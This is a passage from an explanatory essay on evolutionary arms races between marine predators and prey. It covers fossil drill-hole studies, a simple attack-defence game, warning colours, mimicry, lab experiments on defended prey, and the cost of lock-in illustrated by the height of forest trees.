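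Vermeij thought that sea urchins and fish that scrape food from rocks had probably done more than predators to displace brachiopods and stalked sea lilies from shallow water, since brachiopods and sea lilies can't reattach themselves once knocked loose. He could not identify what set off the revolution. Continents were breaking up and the climate was warm, but similar conditions in the Palaeozoic had produced no such change.

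During the revolution, better-defended snails replaced weaker ones in much of the sea, while more kinds of predator became able to open shells. The revolution is therefore poor evidence that good defence makes predation fail. It is less clear whether each change caused the other, a question that later studies examined with much larger samples.

### Drillers grew, but their prey did not

Vermeij believed that snails first drilled prey in the Late Cretaceous and that most older holes came from animals drilling empty shells. Klompmaker, Kowalewski and colleagues (2017), in *Increase in predator-prey size ratios throughout the Phanerozoic history of marine ecosystems*, conclude that predators made most of the Palaeozoic holes too, which gives them a drilling record of about 450 million years.

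Klompmaker and colleagues first measured 556 living predators and the holes they drilled. The predators came from 14 families, mostly snails but also some much smaller animals and single-celled organisms. Larger predators made wider holes, whatever group they belonged to. According to the line the researchers fitted to these measurements, a hole 0.35 millimetres wide suggests a predator about 5 millimetres long, and a hole 3.25 millimetres wide suggests one about 50 millimetres long.

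In data on 6,943 drilled shells of molluscs and brachiopods, the median width of the drill holes grew from 0.35 millimetres in the Ordovician period (485 to 444 million years ago) to 3.25 millimetres in the past 2.6 million years. The median size of the drilled shells showed no trend. The share of a shell's area taken up by the hole rose 67-fold, so the hole's width relative to the shell grew roughly eightfold.

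Hole width alone best fits a random walk, in which each change is as likely to be a decrease as an increase, but the ratio of hole size to prey size best fits a lasting trend. The case for a sustained shift in the predators' favour therefore depends mainly on the ratio.

Klompmaker and colleagues checked several ways the trend could be false. The trend remained when they used only holes from clear cases of predation. They checked this because many drillers are parasites, which are small compared with their hosts, and fewer parasites in later samples could have made the average driller look larger. Brachiopods are common in the older rocks and molluscs in the younger ones, but the ratio did not differ significantly between the two when they came from the same place. It also did not differ significantly between the tropics and cooler regions, or between soft sediment and hard rock.

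Larger predators need more food. Klompmaker and colleagues suggest that predators got more food because prey became more abundant and because molluscs, which contain more flesh than brachiopods, became more common. Cenozoic drillers attacked smaller prey than Palaeozoic drillers of the same size did, perhaps because a small clam provided as much food as a larger brachiopod. Predators may also have grown in response to other predators, as the escalation hypothesis predicts.

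The prey did change in other ways. A larger share of them could move around or lived buried in the sediment, which may have helped them avoid drillers. Thick shells also make each meal take longer. Milius reports in *Ancient attack marks show ocean predators got scarier* that a typical predatory snail drills only 0.01 to 0.02 millimetres an hour, so an extra millimetre of shell would add two to four days. Drilling nevertheless remained viable, and the drillers became larger.

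Vermeij told Milius that the evidence was "very convincing". The evidence supports his view that predators become more powerful over time, but it doesn't show that they became more successful at killing. Every shell in the sample had a hole, so we can't tell from the sample how many prey escaped attack or how many attacks failed.

### When drillers fail

Unfinished drill holes are better evidence of how often attacks succeeded. Kelley and Hansen (1993), in *Evolution of the Naticid Gastropod Predator-Prey System*, examined more than 40,000 shells from the coastal plains of the southern and eastern United States. The shells date from the Late Cretaceous to the early Oligocene, which began 34 million years ago. Moon snails had attacked many of them.

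Drilling frequency was fairly low in the Cretaceous. It rose sharply after the mass extinction 66 million years ago and stayed high until late in the Eocene. It then fell, before recovering to a moderate level in the next epoch, the Oligocene. A study of only part of this record could therefore find a rise, a fall or no change.

Kelley and Hansen found no sign that moon snails became more consistent about where they drilled, which they had also expected, since some parts of a shell are better targets than others. But the prey did become better at surviving attacks. Unfinished holes and shells with several holes became more common between the Cretaceous and the Oligocene, across whole communities and in two kinds of prey that moon snails drilled heavily throughout.

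These results show why a better defence doesn't necessarily reduce the danger to prey. Suppose moon snails attack 10 of 100 clams and kill nine. Later they attack 25 of 100 and kill 20. The clams have become better at surviving an attack, since a fifth of attacks now fail instead of a tenth, but more than twice as many clams die. Something like this may have happened between the Cretaceous and the Oligocene, because both drilling frequency and the signs of failure were higher at the end than at the start.

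A moon snail may have left a hole unfinished because a crab frightened it away or because the prey was too large for it to handle, rather than because the shell was too strong. Still, the trend is some of the best fossil evidence that prey can make attacks less successful.

Drilling on sea urchins began to increase roughly 100 million years after drilling on molluscs did. In *An asynchronous Mesozoic marine revolution*, Petsios, Portell and colleagues (2021) compiled data on 34,823 sea urchins from 263 populations, ranging from the Jurassic to today, and looked for holes made by helmet snails, the only living snails that drill sea urchins to eat them. Drilling remained rare until the Eocene, then increased between about 45 and 31 million years ago, soon after helmet snails had evolved into many new species.

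Many sea urchins had started living buried in the sediment long before, between about 154 and 142 million years ago, so helmet snails can't explain why they did. Fish or crustaceans may have driven them to burrow, but these predators tend to destroy the whole skeleton, leaving little evidence. Petsios and colleagues found no sign that the variety of sea urchins changed in response to the later rise in drilling.

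One reason may be that drilling was concentrated in a few places. Most populations had few or no holes even after the Eocene, although helmet snails have drilled more than 95 per cent of the sea urchins in some recent populations. Another may be that helmet snails rarely fail once they start drilling. Of the 321 holes in the team's own survey, 11 (less than 4 per cent) were unfinished. A slightly thicker skeleton would therefore have saved few sea urchins. But selection for avoiding attack could still be strong where helmet snails are common, because encounters with them are so deadly.

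Poor preservation may have hidden some of the early drilling, because badly worn fossils had slightly fewer visible holes. The link was weak, so poor preservation probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Petsios and colleagues conclude that the Mesozoic marine revolution was a series of changes that affected different animals at different times, rather than a single event.

### Sea lilies that crawl away

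Sea urchins harmed sea lilies, and sea lilies seem to have responded. Sea lilies are relatives of starfish. They catch food with feathery arms, usually at the top of a long stalk. They and the stalkless feather stars make up a group called crinoids. The University of Michigan's *Escalating arms race* describes a study in which Przemysław Gorzelak, Mariusz Salamon and Tomasz Baumiller searched more than 5,000 crinoid fossils from 32 sites in Central Europe for scratches and pits that matched the teeth of sea urchins.

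Bite marks on fossil crinoids generally became more common between 225 and 65 million years ago. Mobile crinoids had fewer bite marks than those fixed in one place, and some could shed the end of their stalk and crawl away. As predatory sea urchins became more diverse, so did mobile crinoids, while fixed ones became less diverse.

Crawling away seems to have helped crinoids escape sea urchins, since mobile crinoids became more varied and now predominate in shallow water. Fewer bite marks could also mean that the urchins killed more of the crinoids they caught, as in the example of the stronger crabs, but this is less likely. Baumiller argues that predators influenced prey much more than prey influenced predators, as the escalation hypothesis predicts.

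Fixed crinoids now live only in deep water, where there are fewer predators, but some remained in the shallows after the Mesozoic. Salamon, Radwańska and colleagues (2024), in *The latest shallow-sea isocrinids from the Miocene of Paratethys*, report stalked crinoids that lived in shallow European seas during the Miocene, which began about 23 million years ago. Vulnerable animals can apparently survive in some places long after better-defended relatives have replaced them elsewhere.

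### Predators became more diverse

In *Supporting Predators*, Bambach (2002) estimated the number of marine genera in each major group of predators over roughly the past 540 million years. He found that predatory genera became more numerous and made up a larger share of all marine genera. If predation were failing as a way of life, we might expect that share to have shrunk.

Predators were never numerous compared with their prey. Bambach therefore offers two explanations for the increase in the share of predatory genera. The sea may have come to support more predators, or its predators may have become more specialised. Energetic kinds of predator also replaced or joined less energetic ones, which suggests that more energy was flowing through the food web.

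*Strong coupling of predation intensity and diversity in the Phanerozoic fossil record* (Huntley and Kowalewski, 2007) compares the frequency of attacks with the diversity of all marine animals, using a database of drill holes and repair scars from 550 million years. The database contains 2,291 records of species from 196 published papers, according to *The Fossil Record of Predation* (Kowalewski and Huntley, 2007). The marks became much more common by the Ordovician, and their frequency rose and fell with the number of genera throughout the 550 million years.

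Huntley and Kowalewski give three possible explanations. Predators may cause more species to evolve. A larger number of species may raise the chance that some evolve complicated ways of attacking, such as drilling. Or both patterns may come from uneven sampling, because palaeontologists are more likely to find rare species and rare kinds of attack where fossils are plentiful.

According to innovations-report's *Study reveals predation-evolution link*, Huntley said that attacks became more common about 50 million years before the changes in armour that earlier researchers had used to date the rise of predation. If predators caused those changes, the response was remarkably slow. But the marks of attack include repair scars as well as drill holes, so more marks don't necessarily mean more deaths.

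### Do the trends move together?

Over the past 540 million years, predators became more diverse, and more of their potential prey could burrow or move. This is weak evidence that one change caused the other, because any two things that increase over a long period will be correlated, even if they are unrelated. A better test is whether they change together from one interval to the next.

In this invented example, the shares of predators and burrowers both rise over five intervals.

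| Interval | Predators | Change | Burrowers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | | 20% | |
| 2 | 14% | +4 | 21% | +1 |
| 3 | 15% | +1 | 26% | +5 |
| 4 | 20% | +5 | 27% | +1 |
| 5 | 21% | +1 | 32% | +5 |

The correlation between the predators' share and the burrowers' share is 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the correlation between the changes in those shares is −0.98, meaning that the burrowers' share increases most when the predators' share increases least.

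Madin, Alroy and colleagues (2006), in *Statistical independence of escalatory ecological trends in Phanerozoic marine invertebrates*, used fossils from around the world to test whether increases in carnivores were linked to increases in burrowing and mobile non-carnivores. Both groups increased over the long term, as expected. But once they removed the long-term drift that the trends shared, the remaining links were either statistically insignificant or could be effects of preservation. For example, many molluscs have shells made of aragonite, a mineral that dissolves easily. A rock that preserves aragonite well may contain more predatory snails and more burrowing clams, even if the living animals had no effect on each other.

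Madin and colleagues found no evidence that escalation drives worldwide trends over millions of years. This finding is the most serious challenge to the idea that predators were the main cause of these changes in marine life.

In *Comment on "Statistical independence of escalatory ecological trends in Phanerozoic marine invertebrates"*, Dietl and Vermeij (2006) replied that the data were unsuitable because worldwide totals combine places and animals with different histories, and counts of groups can't show how selection acted on them. In *Response to comments on "Statistical independence of escalatory ecological trends in Phanerozoic marine invertebrates"*, Madin, Alroy and colleagues (2006) answered that this did not challenge their results. They argued that escalation is a less important theory if it is visible only at a fine scale, and that its supporters need to test whether it is visible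 there instead of asserting it. They added that escalation had no effect on how often the groups occurred either, so the lack of an effect was not limited to counts of diversity.

The later study of sea urchins gives some support to both sides. Drilling increased about 100 million years later on sea urchins than on molluscs, so combining data from the two groups could hide a real response in either. But if predators and prey affect each other only in some groups and at different times, escalation explains less of the history of life than Vermeij proposed.

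A test that compares changes in the same interval can also miss a delayed response. In the table, burrowers increase most in the interval after predators do. If we compare each change in predators with the next change in burrowers, the correlation becomes 0.97. However, anyone who tries many delays will eventually find one that fits by chance, so a convincing test needs a reason to expect a particular delay.

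The dispute matters more for the idea of an arms race than for the hope that defence makes predation fail, because Madin and colleagues did not find that carnivores declined. If the increases in predators and defences are unrelated, predators may have diversified simply because there was more food. Defences would then have neither driven predators out nor made them stronger.

### Thicker armour in the Cambrian

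*Adaptive responses in Cambrian predator and prey highlight the arms race* (Bicknell, Campione and colleagues, 2025) examines a single species at the kind of fine scale that Dietl and Vermeij had in mind. *Lapworthella fasciculata*, a small animal with an armour of phosphate plates, lived in what is now South Australia about 517 million years ago. A predator had punched holes in more than 200 of the plates. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *Study Reveals Oldest-Known Evolutionary "Arms Race"*, the predator was probably a soft-bodied mollusc or worm, and the largest plates were slightly smaller than an apple seed.

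The plates became thicker over time, and a larger share of them had holes. If only the prey had changed, holes should have become rarer, so the predator must have attacked more often or become better at piercing armour. Cosmos' *Evidence of a 517-million-year-old "arms race" in the ocean* reports that the holes stayed the same width, so the predator probably didn't improve by growing larger, although later drillers did.

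ScienceAlert reports that the share of plates with holes peaked at almost 4 per cent. The plates then thickened again, and the share fell to about 2 per cent. Thicker armour may have halved the success rate of attacks, at least for a time, or attacks may have become less frequent. The number of holes isn't enough to tell which happened.

Even these small percentages could reflect considerable selection. Each animal had many plates, so the predator could have attacked much more than 4 per cent of the animals. Bicknell and colleagues regard their results as evidence of the oldest known arms race within a species' lifetime. The evidence is stronger for the prey's side, because they could measure the armour directly but had to infer the predator's improvement from the holes.

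Fossils from the Grand Canyon suggest where such contests may have been most intense. Mussini, Hagadorn and colleagues extracted 1,539 tiny fossils from two fist-sized pieces of rock about 505 million years old (*Evolutionary escalation in an exceptionally preserved Cambrian biota from the Grand Canyon*, 2025). Most came from priapulid worms, including a new species with rows of teeth that ended in fine branching filaments. Others came from crustaceans that filtered food from the water and molluscs that scraped it from surfaces.

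These animals lived in a shallow sea with plenty of oxygen and food. Other famous Cambrian fossils, such as those of the Burgess Shale in Canada, come from places with less oxygen. Mussini and colleagues argue that rich conditions let animals evolve complicated body parts that required more resources than were available elsewhere.

This fits Vermeij's expectation that new adaptations arise when resources are plentiful. But the fossils show how animals fed, not how often they attacked each other or defended themselves. Most of the equipment was for gathering small pieces of food, so the fossils are better evidence of competition for food than of an arms race between predators and defended prey. Nearly all of them also came from one of the two pieces of rock, so they show one spot on the sea floor in detail but can't show how common such communities were.

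### Which kinds of success fossils can measure

Fossil evidence is best for two of the four meanings of predatory success: the share of attacks that succeed and predators' share of all genera. The evidence on attacks is mainly about predators that drill into their prey, because an unfinished hole records a failed attack and a finished one usually records a kill. Repair scars record only failed attacks, so they can't provide a success rate on their own.

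It is hard to tell from fossils how many predators there were. Helmet snails prey on sea urchins, for example, but the two are very rarely found in the same fossil deposits, so we can't just count the predators per prey animal. Larger drill holes in prey suggest larger predators, but a few big drillers could have replaced many small ones. The share of all energy that predators took is equally hard to estimate.

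Researchers can learn almost nothing about fitness from fossils, because they cannot count the descendants of an individual snail. The closest evidence is the growing share of genera that are predatory, which suggests that predatory lineages produced new genera faster than other lineages or died out less often. But even if genera of hunting snails multiply, an individual hunting snail may leave fewer young than one that feeds on dead animals.

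Researchers also cannot compare the real ocean with one in which prey never evolved thick shells. Predators became larger and more diverse during a period when the sea's food supply probably grew, but they might have prospered even more if their prey had been easier to eat. Defences could therefore have made attacks less rewarding for hundreds of millions of years without causing any visible decline in predators.

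## When cheaper defence makes attack rarer

In a simple game between predators and prey, cheaper defence makes attacks rarer but never ends them. The game is an illustration and doesn't describe any real species. Real predators have more options than the game allows, and the result doesn't hold when some of those options are included.

### The attack–defence game

Each prey animal either gives up *c* to have a defence or goes without one. An undefended animal loses *L* if a predator attacks it. Each predator either gives up *k* to attack the prey it meets or leaves it alone. An attack brings the predator *G* if the prey is undefended and nothing otherwise, and predators can't tell which prey are defended before attacking.

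Let *a* be the share of prey that predators attack. An animal with the defence always loses *c*, and an animal without it loses *aL* on average, so the defence spreads whenever *a* is above *c*/*L*. Now let *d* be the share of prey with the defence. An attack then brings (1 − *d*)*G* − *k* on average, so predators do well to attack only while *d* is below 1 − *k*/*G*. The two sides balance when

*a* = *c*/*L* and *d* = 1 − *k*/*G*.

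The table uses *L* = 100 and *G* = 20.

| | *c* = 5, *k* = 2 | Cheaper defence: *c* = 1, *k* = 2 | Dearer attack: *c* = 5, *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey that predators attack | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Prey with the defence | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Attacks that succeed | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Prey that predators kill | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Average loss per prey animal | 5 | 1 | 5 |

A less burdensome defence cuts attacks by four fifths. It can't cut them to zero, because if attacks stopped, an animal without the defence would save *c* and risk nothing. Such animals would spread until attacking was worthwhile again. Prey still lose *c* on average, either through the defence itself or, if they lack it, through attacks.

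When attacking takes more resources, predators attack as often as before but kill twice as many prey, because more of the prey have stopped defending themselves.

The share of attacks that succeed is the same in the first two columns, so measuring only that share would miss the drop in attacks. Predators also gain exactly as much from attacking as from leaving prey alone, however much prey give up to defend themselves. As attacks become rarer in this game, the predators that still attack do no worse.

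The two populations tend to cycle around the balance point instead of settling on it. When attacks are rare, undefended prey spread, which makes attacking worthwhile. As attacks become common, the defence spreads again and attacks fall. In the standard equations for populations of this kind, these cycles never die out, and small cycles take about twice as long when *c* is 1 as when it is 5.

All this assumes that the defence never fails. If it fails in a share *f* of attacks and every animal has it, an attack brings an average gain of *fG* − *k*. This is positive when *f* is above *k*/*G*, which is 10 per cent when *k* is 2. A defence that failed in one attack in eight would then deter no attackers, however little it burdened the prey.

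### Why some attacks have to fail

In the game's first column, nine attacks in ten fail. Vermeij argued in 1982 that prey can't evolve defences unless some attacks fail, so a high failure rate doesn't mean predators are close to giving up.

A predator has to find its prey, catch it and overcome it, and failures at each stage select for a different defence. Snails that crabs often overlook can evolve better camouflage even if crabs kill every snail they find. The argument therefore holds only if "attack" includes the search.

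In Vermeij's view, prey that predators always overcome usually survive in refuges, though a few may survive by breeding faster than predators can eat them.

### Predators that can break the defence or can't afford to stop

If a predator can break the defence for an extra *w*, attacking a defended animal brings *G* − *k* − *w*. The attack is worthwhile whenever *w* is below *G* − *k*, which is 18 in the original example. If *w* is 10, the predator gains 8 from a defended animal instead of the 18 it would gain from an undefended one, so the defence cuts the return on attack by more than half but doesn't deter the predator.

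This condition does not depend on *c*, the fitness that prey lose by defending themselves, so even a defence with a very small *c* fails if predators also lose little by breaking it. Garter snakes evolved resistance to the newts' poison even though it weakened their muscles, and that loss was evidently small enough. A defence that every predator can break saves no lives, so selection should either remove it or make it stronger.

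Hunger also changes the game. So far, a predator that leaves prey alone has lost nothing. If it instead loses *s* by going without food, it should attack as long as (1 − *d*)*G* − *k* is better than −*s*, and the balance moves to

*d* = 1 − (*k* − *s*)/*G*.

With *s* = 1, attacks stop being worthwhile only once 95 per cent of prey have the defence. With *s* above 2, a failed attack is better than no attack, so the predator keeps attacking even if all prey have the defence. A starving fox, for example, should chase a rabbit it will almost certainly not catch. The defence never deters such a predator, but it may cause predators to starve, and attacks then become rarer because there are fewer predators.

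### Fewer predators

Yoshida, Ellner and colleagues (2007), in *Cryptic Population Dynamics*, studied a model in which neither predators nor prey make choices. Predators multiply when they eat and die at a steady rate. They feed on a single prey species with two types, and the better-defended type reproduces a little more slowly.

When defence slows a prey type's population growth only slightly, the number of predators at the balance point is roughly proportional to that slowdown, so halving the slowdown roughly halves the number of predators. The reason is the same as in the game. The two types of prey can coexist only if predators slow the undefended type's growth as much as defence slows the other's, and fewer predators are needed to match a smaller slowdown. The total number of prey hardly changes.

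As the cost of defence approaches zero, the cycles lengthen without limit, and predator numbers swing more widely relative to their average. Small populations with wide swings can easily die out by chance. The equations miss this risk because they allow a population to recover from a thousandth of an animal. Very cheap defence may therefore be more dangerous to predators than the model suggests.

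Yoshida and colleagues compared the model with experiments on rotifers, which are microscopic animals, and the single-celled algae they eat. When all the algae descended from a single cell, both populations rose and fell in short cycles. When the algae were genetically diverse, the rotifer population in some runs still rose and fell, but the number of algae stayed almost constant. Yoshida and colleagues infer that defended and undefended algae were replacing each other, which kept the total steady.

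Researchers could check this explanation in *E. coli* bacteria and a virus that kills them, because resistant bacteria in some of the experiments carried a genetic marker. After they added the resistant strain, the total number of bacteria stopped cycling. The virus survived on the minority of bacteria that were still vulnerable, and its numbers varied by a factor of about 100,000.

These experiments are better evidence for the cycles than for the link between how much a defence burdens the prey and how many predators there are, since the researchers didn't compare defences with light and heavy burdens. They also show that someone who saw a steady algae population beside a fluctuating rotifer population could easily conclude, wrongly, that the rotifers ate something else.

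### Attack moves to weaker prey

A predator that meets a strong defence can also look for easier prey. Diatoms are single-celled algae with shells of silica, the main ingredient of glass. Copepods, tiny crustaceans, crush these shells with teeth that may also contain silica. Young copepods grow new teeth each time they moult, but adults can't replace theirs.

In *A siliceous arms race in pelagic plankton*, Ryderheim, Olesen and Kiørboe (2024) fed adult copepods one of three foods for two weeks. The copepods had never eaten diatoms before. Two of the foods were diatoms, one large and one small, grown in dim light so that their shells contained more silica. The third was a dinoflagellate, a single-celled organism without a silica shell. The odds that a tooth was broken or cracked were about five times as high in the copepods that ate diatoms as in those that ate the dinoflagellate. The large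 diatom also blunted a row of fine points on all 18 jaws examined from that group, while the points were intact in the other two groups.

The team then glued copepods to human hairs and filmed them catching single cells. The copepods rejected diatoms more often than dinoflagellates, and thick-shelled diatoms more often than thin-shelled ones of the same species. Two weeks of eating diatoms made them choosier. Compared with copepods raised on dinoflagellates, their odds of rejecting a thick-shelled cell were about 1.5 times as high for the large diatom and 1.8 times as high for the small one. Those that had eaten the large diatom were no more likely to reject dinoflagellates. Each of these tests used only three copepods from each group, so the evidence for choosiness is weaker than the evidence for damaged teeth.

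Ryderheim and colleagues suggest that the copepods either avoid further damage or can no longer crush thick shells. Either way, a thick shell protects a diatom. Part of the benefit goes to other diatoms, because the one that cracks a copepod's tooth may still die, and the copepod rejects others it catches later.

The copepods received one kind of cell at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how they would make up for the food they rejected. In an invented example of what could happen in the sea, a copepod meets 100 diatoms and 100 dinoflagellates a day and eats 25 of each. After the diatoms grow thicker shells, it eats 5 diatoms and 45 dinoflagellates, and is as well fed as before. Each diatom's daily risk of being eaten falls from 25 to 5 per cent, but each dinoflagellate's rises from 25 to 45 per cent.

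The diatoms' defence has moved the losses to the dinoflagellates, so biologists who studied only the diatoms would wrongly conclude that it had made predation fail. This protection also depends on the diatoms being better defended than their neighbours. If the dinoflagellates improved by as much, the copepod would have no reason to prefer either.

The weaker victims may eventually run out. *Hidden defensive morphology in rotifers* describes two species of rotifer that grow defences when they sense a larger, predatory rotifer. When they lived with the predator, the better-defended species did well, while the other survived only at a very low density. The two also competed for food, so predation may not explain the whole difference. But if a predator uses up its easy prey, it has to break the defences of the rest, find something else to eat or starve.

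### Warning colours

If predators can see which prey have the defence, they attack only prey without it, and each attack gives the predator a payoff of 18. An undefended animal loses 100 whenever a predator finds it, so almost all prey adopt the defence and attacks nearly stop.

Armour and spines can deter attacks. *Ecology of Fear (2021)* gives the example of a pangolin, a scaly mammal that eats termites. Many predators don't try to attack it, because getting past the scales would take too much time and effort. The pangolin can keep feeding as a lion approaches and roll into a ball at the last moment. But species with armour, spines or noxious chemicals are usually the exception, probably because these defences are a permanent burden. More animals rely on hiding, running away or being active when their predators are not.

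Predators usually can't see that prey is poisonous, so they may have to attack to find out. The attack wastes the predator's effort and may kill the prey. An honest warning can therefore benefit both sides, as *Aposematic signalling in prey-predator systems* (Scaramangas and Broom, 2022) explains. However, bright warning colours also make prey easier to find. The numbers below are invented.

| Poisonous prey | Chance that a predator notices it | Chance that the predator then attacks | Chance that the attack kills | Overall risk |
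|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 10% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| Bright, predators inexperienced | 80% | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Bright, predators experienced | 80% | 5% | 50% | 2% |

Bright colours put bad-tasting prey at risk until predators learn to associate the colours with the taste. In an earlier model that Scaramangas and Broom describe, each encounter with such prey reduces the predator's chance of attacking by a fixed proportion. If the proportion is a half, a bird that at first attacks every such insect will attack only one in 32 after five encounters. Each new bird still kills some insects while it learns, so warning colours can make attacks rare without ending them.

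Colour is a less reliable guide to how strong the poison is. *Warning displays may function as honest signals of toxicity* (Blount, Speed and colleagues, 2008) models animals whose colour and poison compete for the same resources. Brighter animals are more poisonous when those resources are scarce. When they are plentiful, the most poisonous animals are duller, because they can survive an attack without a strong warning display and gain by being harder to see. Scaramangas and Broom also find that brightness and poison can increase together or change in opposite directions.

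### Cheats and mimics

In the model by Blount and colleagues, the chance that a predator attacks depends on the average amount of poison in the whole prey population. If that average rises from zero to five units, the chance falls from 100 to 61 per cent. One animal in a large population barely affects the average, so its own poison helps it survive an attack but does almost nothing to prevent one.

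This gives each animal a reason to leave the defence to the others. *Intragroup and intragenomic conflict over chemical defense against predators* treats the protection as partly a public good, and argues that some members of a group can be expected to cheat when predators can't easily tell who is poisonous. Mattila and colleagues report that biologists have found such cheats in many kinds of poisonous animal, including *Heliconius* butterflies. These cheats correspond to the 10 per cent of prey that go without the defence in the game.

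Harmless species can also copy the colours of poisonous ones. According to *Diversity in warning coloration*, cheats and mimics both weaken the signal and make an attack on any individual more likely. Predators lose as well, because after a harmless meal they may eat a poisonous animal that looks the same.

How many imitators a signal can bear depends on how bad the poison is. Let *m* be the share of harmless animals among those that look alike, and let *h* be the harm to a predator that eats a poisonous one. Attacking is worthwhile when

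*mG* − (1 − *m*)*h* − *k* > 0, or *m* > (*k* + *h*)/(*G* + *h*).

With *G* = 20 and *k* = 2, predators should attack when more than 10 per cent of the animals are harmless, if eating a poisonous one brings neither gain nor harm. If the poison does harm worth 20, the threshold rises to 55 per cent, so a dangerous species can protect more imitators than it has members.

Other food raises the threshold further. If the predator could gain 4 from other prey in the same time, it should attack only when more than 65 per cent of prey with the warning are harmless. Similarly, in a model in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, predators with enough other prey don't need to test whether the warning is true, and mimics may weaken it much less.

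Some predators knowingly eat poisonous prey. *Increased predation of nutrient-enriched aposematic prey* describes experiments in which birds ate more chemically defended prey when it was more nutritious. In earlier work, birds ate less of it when the undefended alternatives were more nutritious. The same dose of poison can therefore protect a thin insect better than a fat one, and a defence that works when food is plentiful may fail when birds are hungry.

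### Defences that removed a predator

In the game, undefended prey come back whenever predators become rare, which keeps the predators from dying out. A defence could still wipe out the predators if undefended prey came back too slowly.

Hermann and Becks tested this with rotifers and two strains of algae in *Change in prey genotype frequency rescues predator from extinction* (2022). One strain grew in clumps that were hard to eat, and the other grew faster but had little defence. They added salt, which raised the rotifers' death rate but had no significant effect on the algae. They followed ten populations for each combination of salt treatment and starting mixture of strains.

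At the lowest salt level, the rotifers thrived even when all the algae were of the defended strain, and only one population died out. At the middle level, the outcome depended on the starting mixture. When at least 90 per cent of the algae were defended, all but one of the rotifer populations died out within eight days. When 70 per cent were defended, rotifer numbers typically fell, undefended algae multiplied, and many of the rotifer populations recovered. At the highest level, most populations died out whatever they ate.

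Defence therefore removed the predator only when something else was also killing it and few easy prey were left. Hermann and Becks expect the predator's rescue to be less likely in the short run if defence puts algae at only a small disadvantage, because undefended algae would then return slowly. They didn't test this, but it is one of the better arguments for hoping that such a defence can end predation.

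Bacteria can eliminate a virus by evolving resistance to it. *The effect of phage genetic diversity on bacterial resistance evolution* (Broniewski, Meaden and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a virus multiplied at first in cultures of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, then declined and was extinct by the sixth day. Some bacteria had stored pieces of the virus's DNA, which let them recognise and destroy it through an immune system called CRISPR. Others had changed their surface so that the virus couldn't attach.

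The more varied virus populations died out about as fast as the uniform ones. The researchers had expected that they might last longer, since some of their members could get past the immune system. The varied viruses did infect some bacteria that had stored a single piece of DNA, but they couldn't infect bacteria with two stored pieces or a changed surface. In the game's terms, *w* was too high for any virus in the flask to meet.

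This outcome does not occur with all viruses. *Resistance mutation supply modulates the benefit of CRISPR immunity against virulent phages* finds that, in the same species of bacterium, CRISPR is not highly effective against virulent viruses and rescued only some of the test populations. The virus that Yoshida and colleagues studied survived alongside resistant bacteria. In the model in *Dynamics of adaptive immunity against phage in bacterial populations* (Bradde, Vucelja and colleagues, 2017), bacteria and viruses can coexist or one can drive the other extinct, depending on how easily bacteria gain immunity and how well it works.

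### Predators that changed their ways

Outside the laboratory, a strong defence more often changes what a predator attacks. People brought poisonous cane toads to Australia, where many native predators died after eating them. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues report in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (2024) that some freshwater crocodile populations fell by more than 70 per cent. The team removed the poison from 2,395 toad carcasses, added a chemical that causes nausea, and put them out as bait. Wild crocodiles soon learned to avoid the toad baits but kept eating chicken.

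Some predators have adapted without training. *Choose your meals carefully* reports that blacksnakes became less likely to attack toads and less sensitive to the poison. They also became less able to swallow a toad large enough to kill them. The toads had not evolved their poison against these predators, so the toads' arrival shows what happens when a strong defence appears before either side has adapted to the other. Even then, the usual result was fewer predators, or predators that avoided toads.

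Cuckoos face a similar choice. They are predatory in the broad sense because they lay their eggs in other birds' nests and live on care meant for the hosts' young. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* argues that if hosts keep their defences when cuckoos become scarce, cuckoos must either specialise further or keep moving to new hosts. If hosts quickly raise their defences whenever cuckoos increase, cuckoos could die out locally. But the warblers in that study relaxed their defences as cuckoos declined, much as prey do in the game.

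The clear cases of a defence eliminating an enemy thus come from laboratory flasks, where the enemy had only one kind of prey, could not leave and had only days to adapt. Such cases may be more common in nature than they appear, because a specialised predator that starved when its prey became too well defended would leave the same fossils as one that died out for any other reason. Cases in which defence made a predator give up predation altogether are even harder to find. The crocodiles kept hunting other animals, and a cuckoo that abandons one host still needs another to raise its young.

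## Are lineages locked into costly defences?

Because defence seldom gets rid of predators, most prey have to go on defending themselves. A lineage is locked in if it keeps paying for attack or defence because dropping it alone would be worse. But a fish would also do worse without gills, and nobody thinks of gills as a trap. Lock-in is a real burden only if two further conditions hold, so there are three to test:

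- An animal that drops the defence while its enemies stay the same does worse.
- Both sides would do better if both spent less.
- The lineage can't easily get rid of the defence when circumstances change.

A defence can meet one of these conditions without the others. Thick shells might save many snails from crabs today, for example, yet disappear within a century if the crabs died out.

### Why trees are tall

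In *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), Dawkins points out that a tree standing alone in a field would catch just as much sunlight if its crown lay spread out on the ground, and it would save the wood in its trunk. In a forest, though, trees grow tall because their neighbours are tall and would otherwise shade them.

The invented numbers below show what a tree has left for making seeds after it has paid for its trunk.

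| | Neighbour is short | Neighbour is tall |
|---|---|---|
| **Short tree** | 5 | 1 |
| **Tall tree** | 6 | 2 |

A tree gets one more unit of payoff by growing tall, whatever its neighbour does. Both therefore grow tall and get 2 units each, although they would get 5 each if both stayed short. Together they catch the same amount of light either way, but when both are tall, each puts the other 3 units into wood.

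Dawkins imagines a "Forest of Friendship" in which every tree stops at 10 feet. A mutant that grows to 11 feet benefits more from the extra light than it loses by growing the extra wood, so its descendants spread. Once all the trees are 11 feet tall, they get no more light than before, but each has to grow a longer trunk. Selection then favours 12 feet, and so on, until the extra light no longer makes up for growing another foot of trunk.

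Suppose an extra foot of height always brings a tree 3 units of sugar, growing the eleventh foot takes 1 unit, and each foot after that takes 0.02 units more than the last. The trees stop at about 110 feet. By then each has put about 200 units into its trunk, and none gets more light than it did at 10 feet.

Forest trees therefore meet the first two conditions, but they may not meet the one about reversal. If a tall species reached an island with no other trees and grew in scattered places, shorter individuals would have more resources left for seeds, and the species could evolve to be shorter.

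### What predators and prey could save

If all the trees in a forest shrink by the same amount, each keeps its share of the light and needs less wood. With a snail and a crab, however, any change in the crab's catch that helps one harms the other, so they could both gain from restraint only through what they save on shells and claws.

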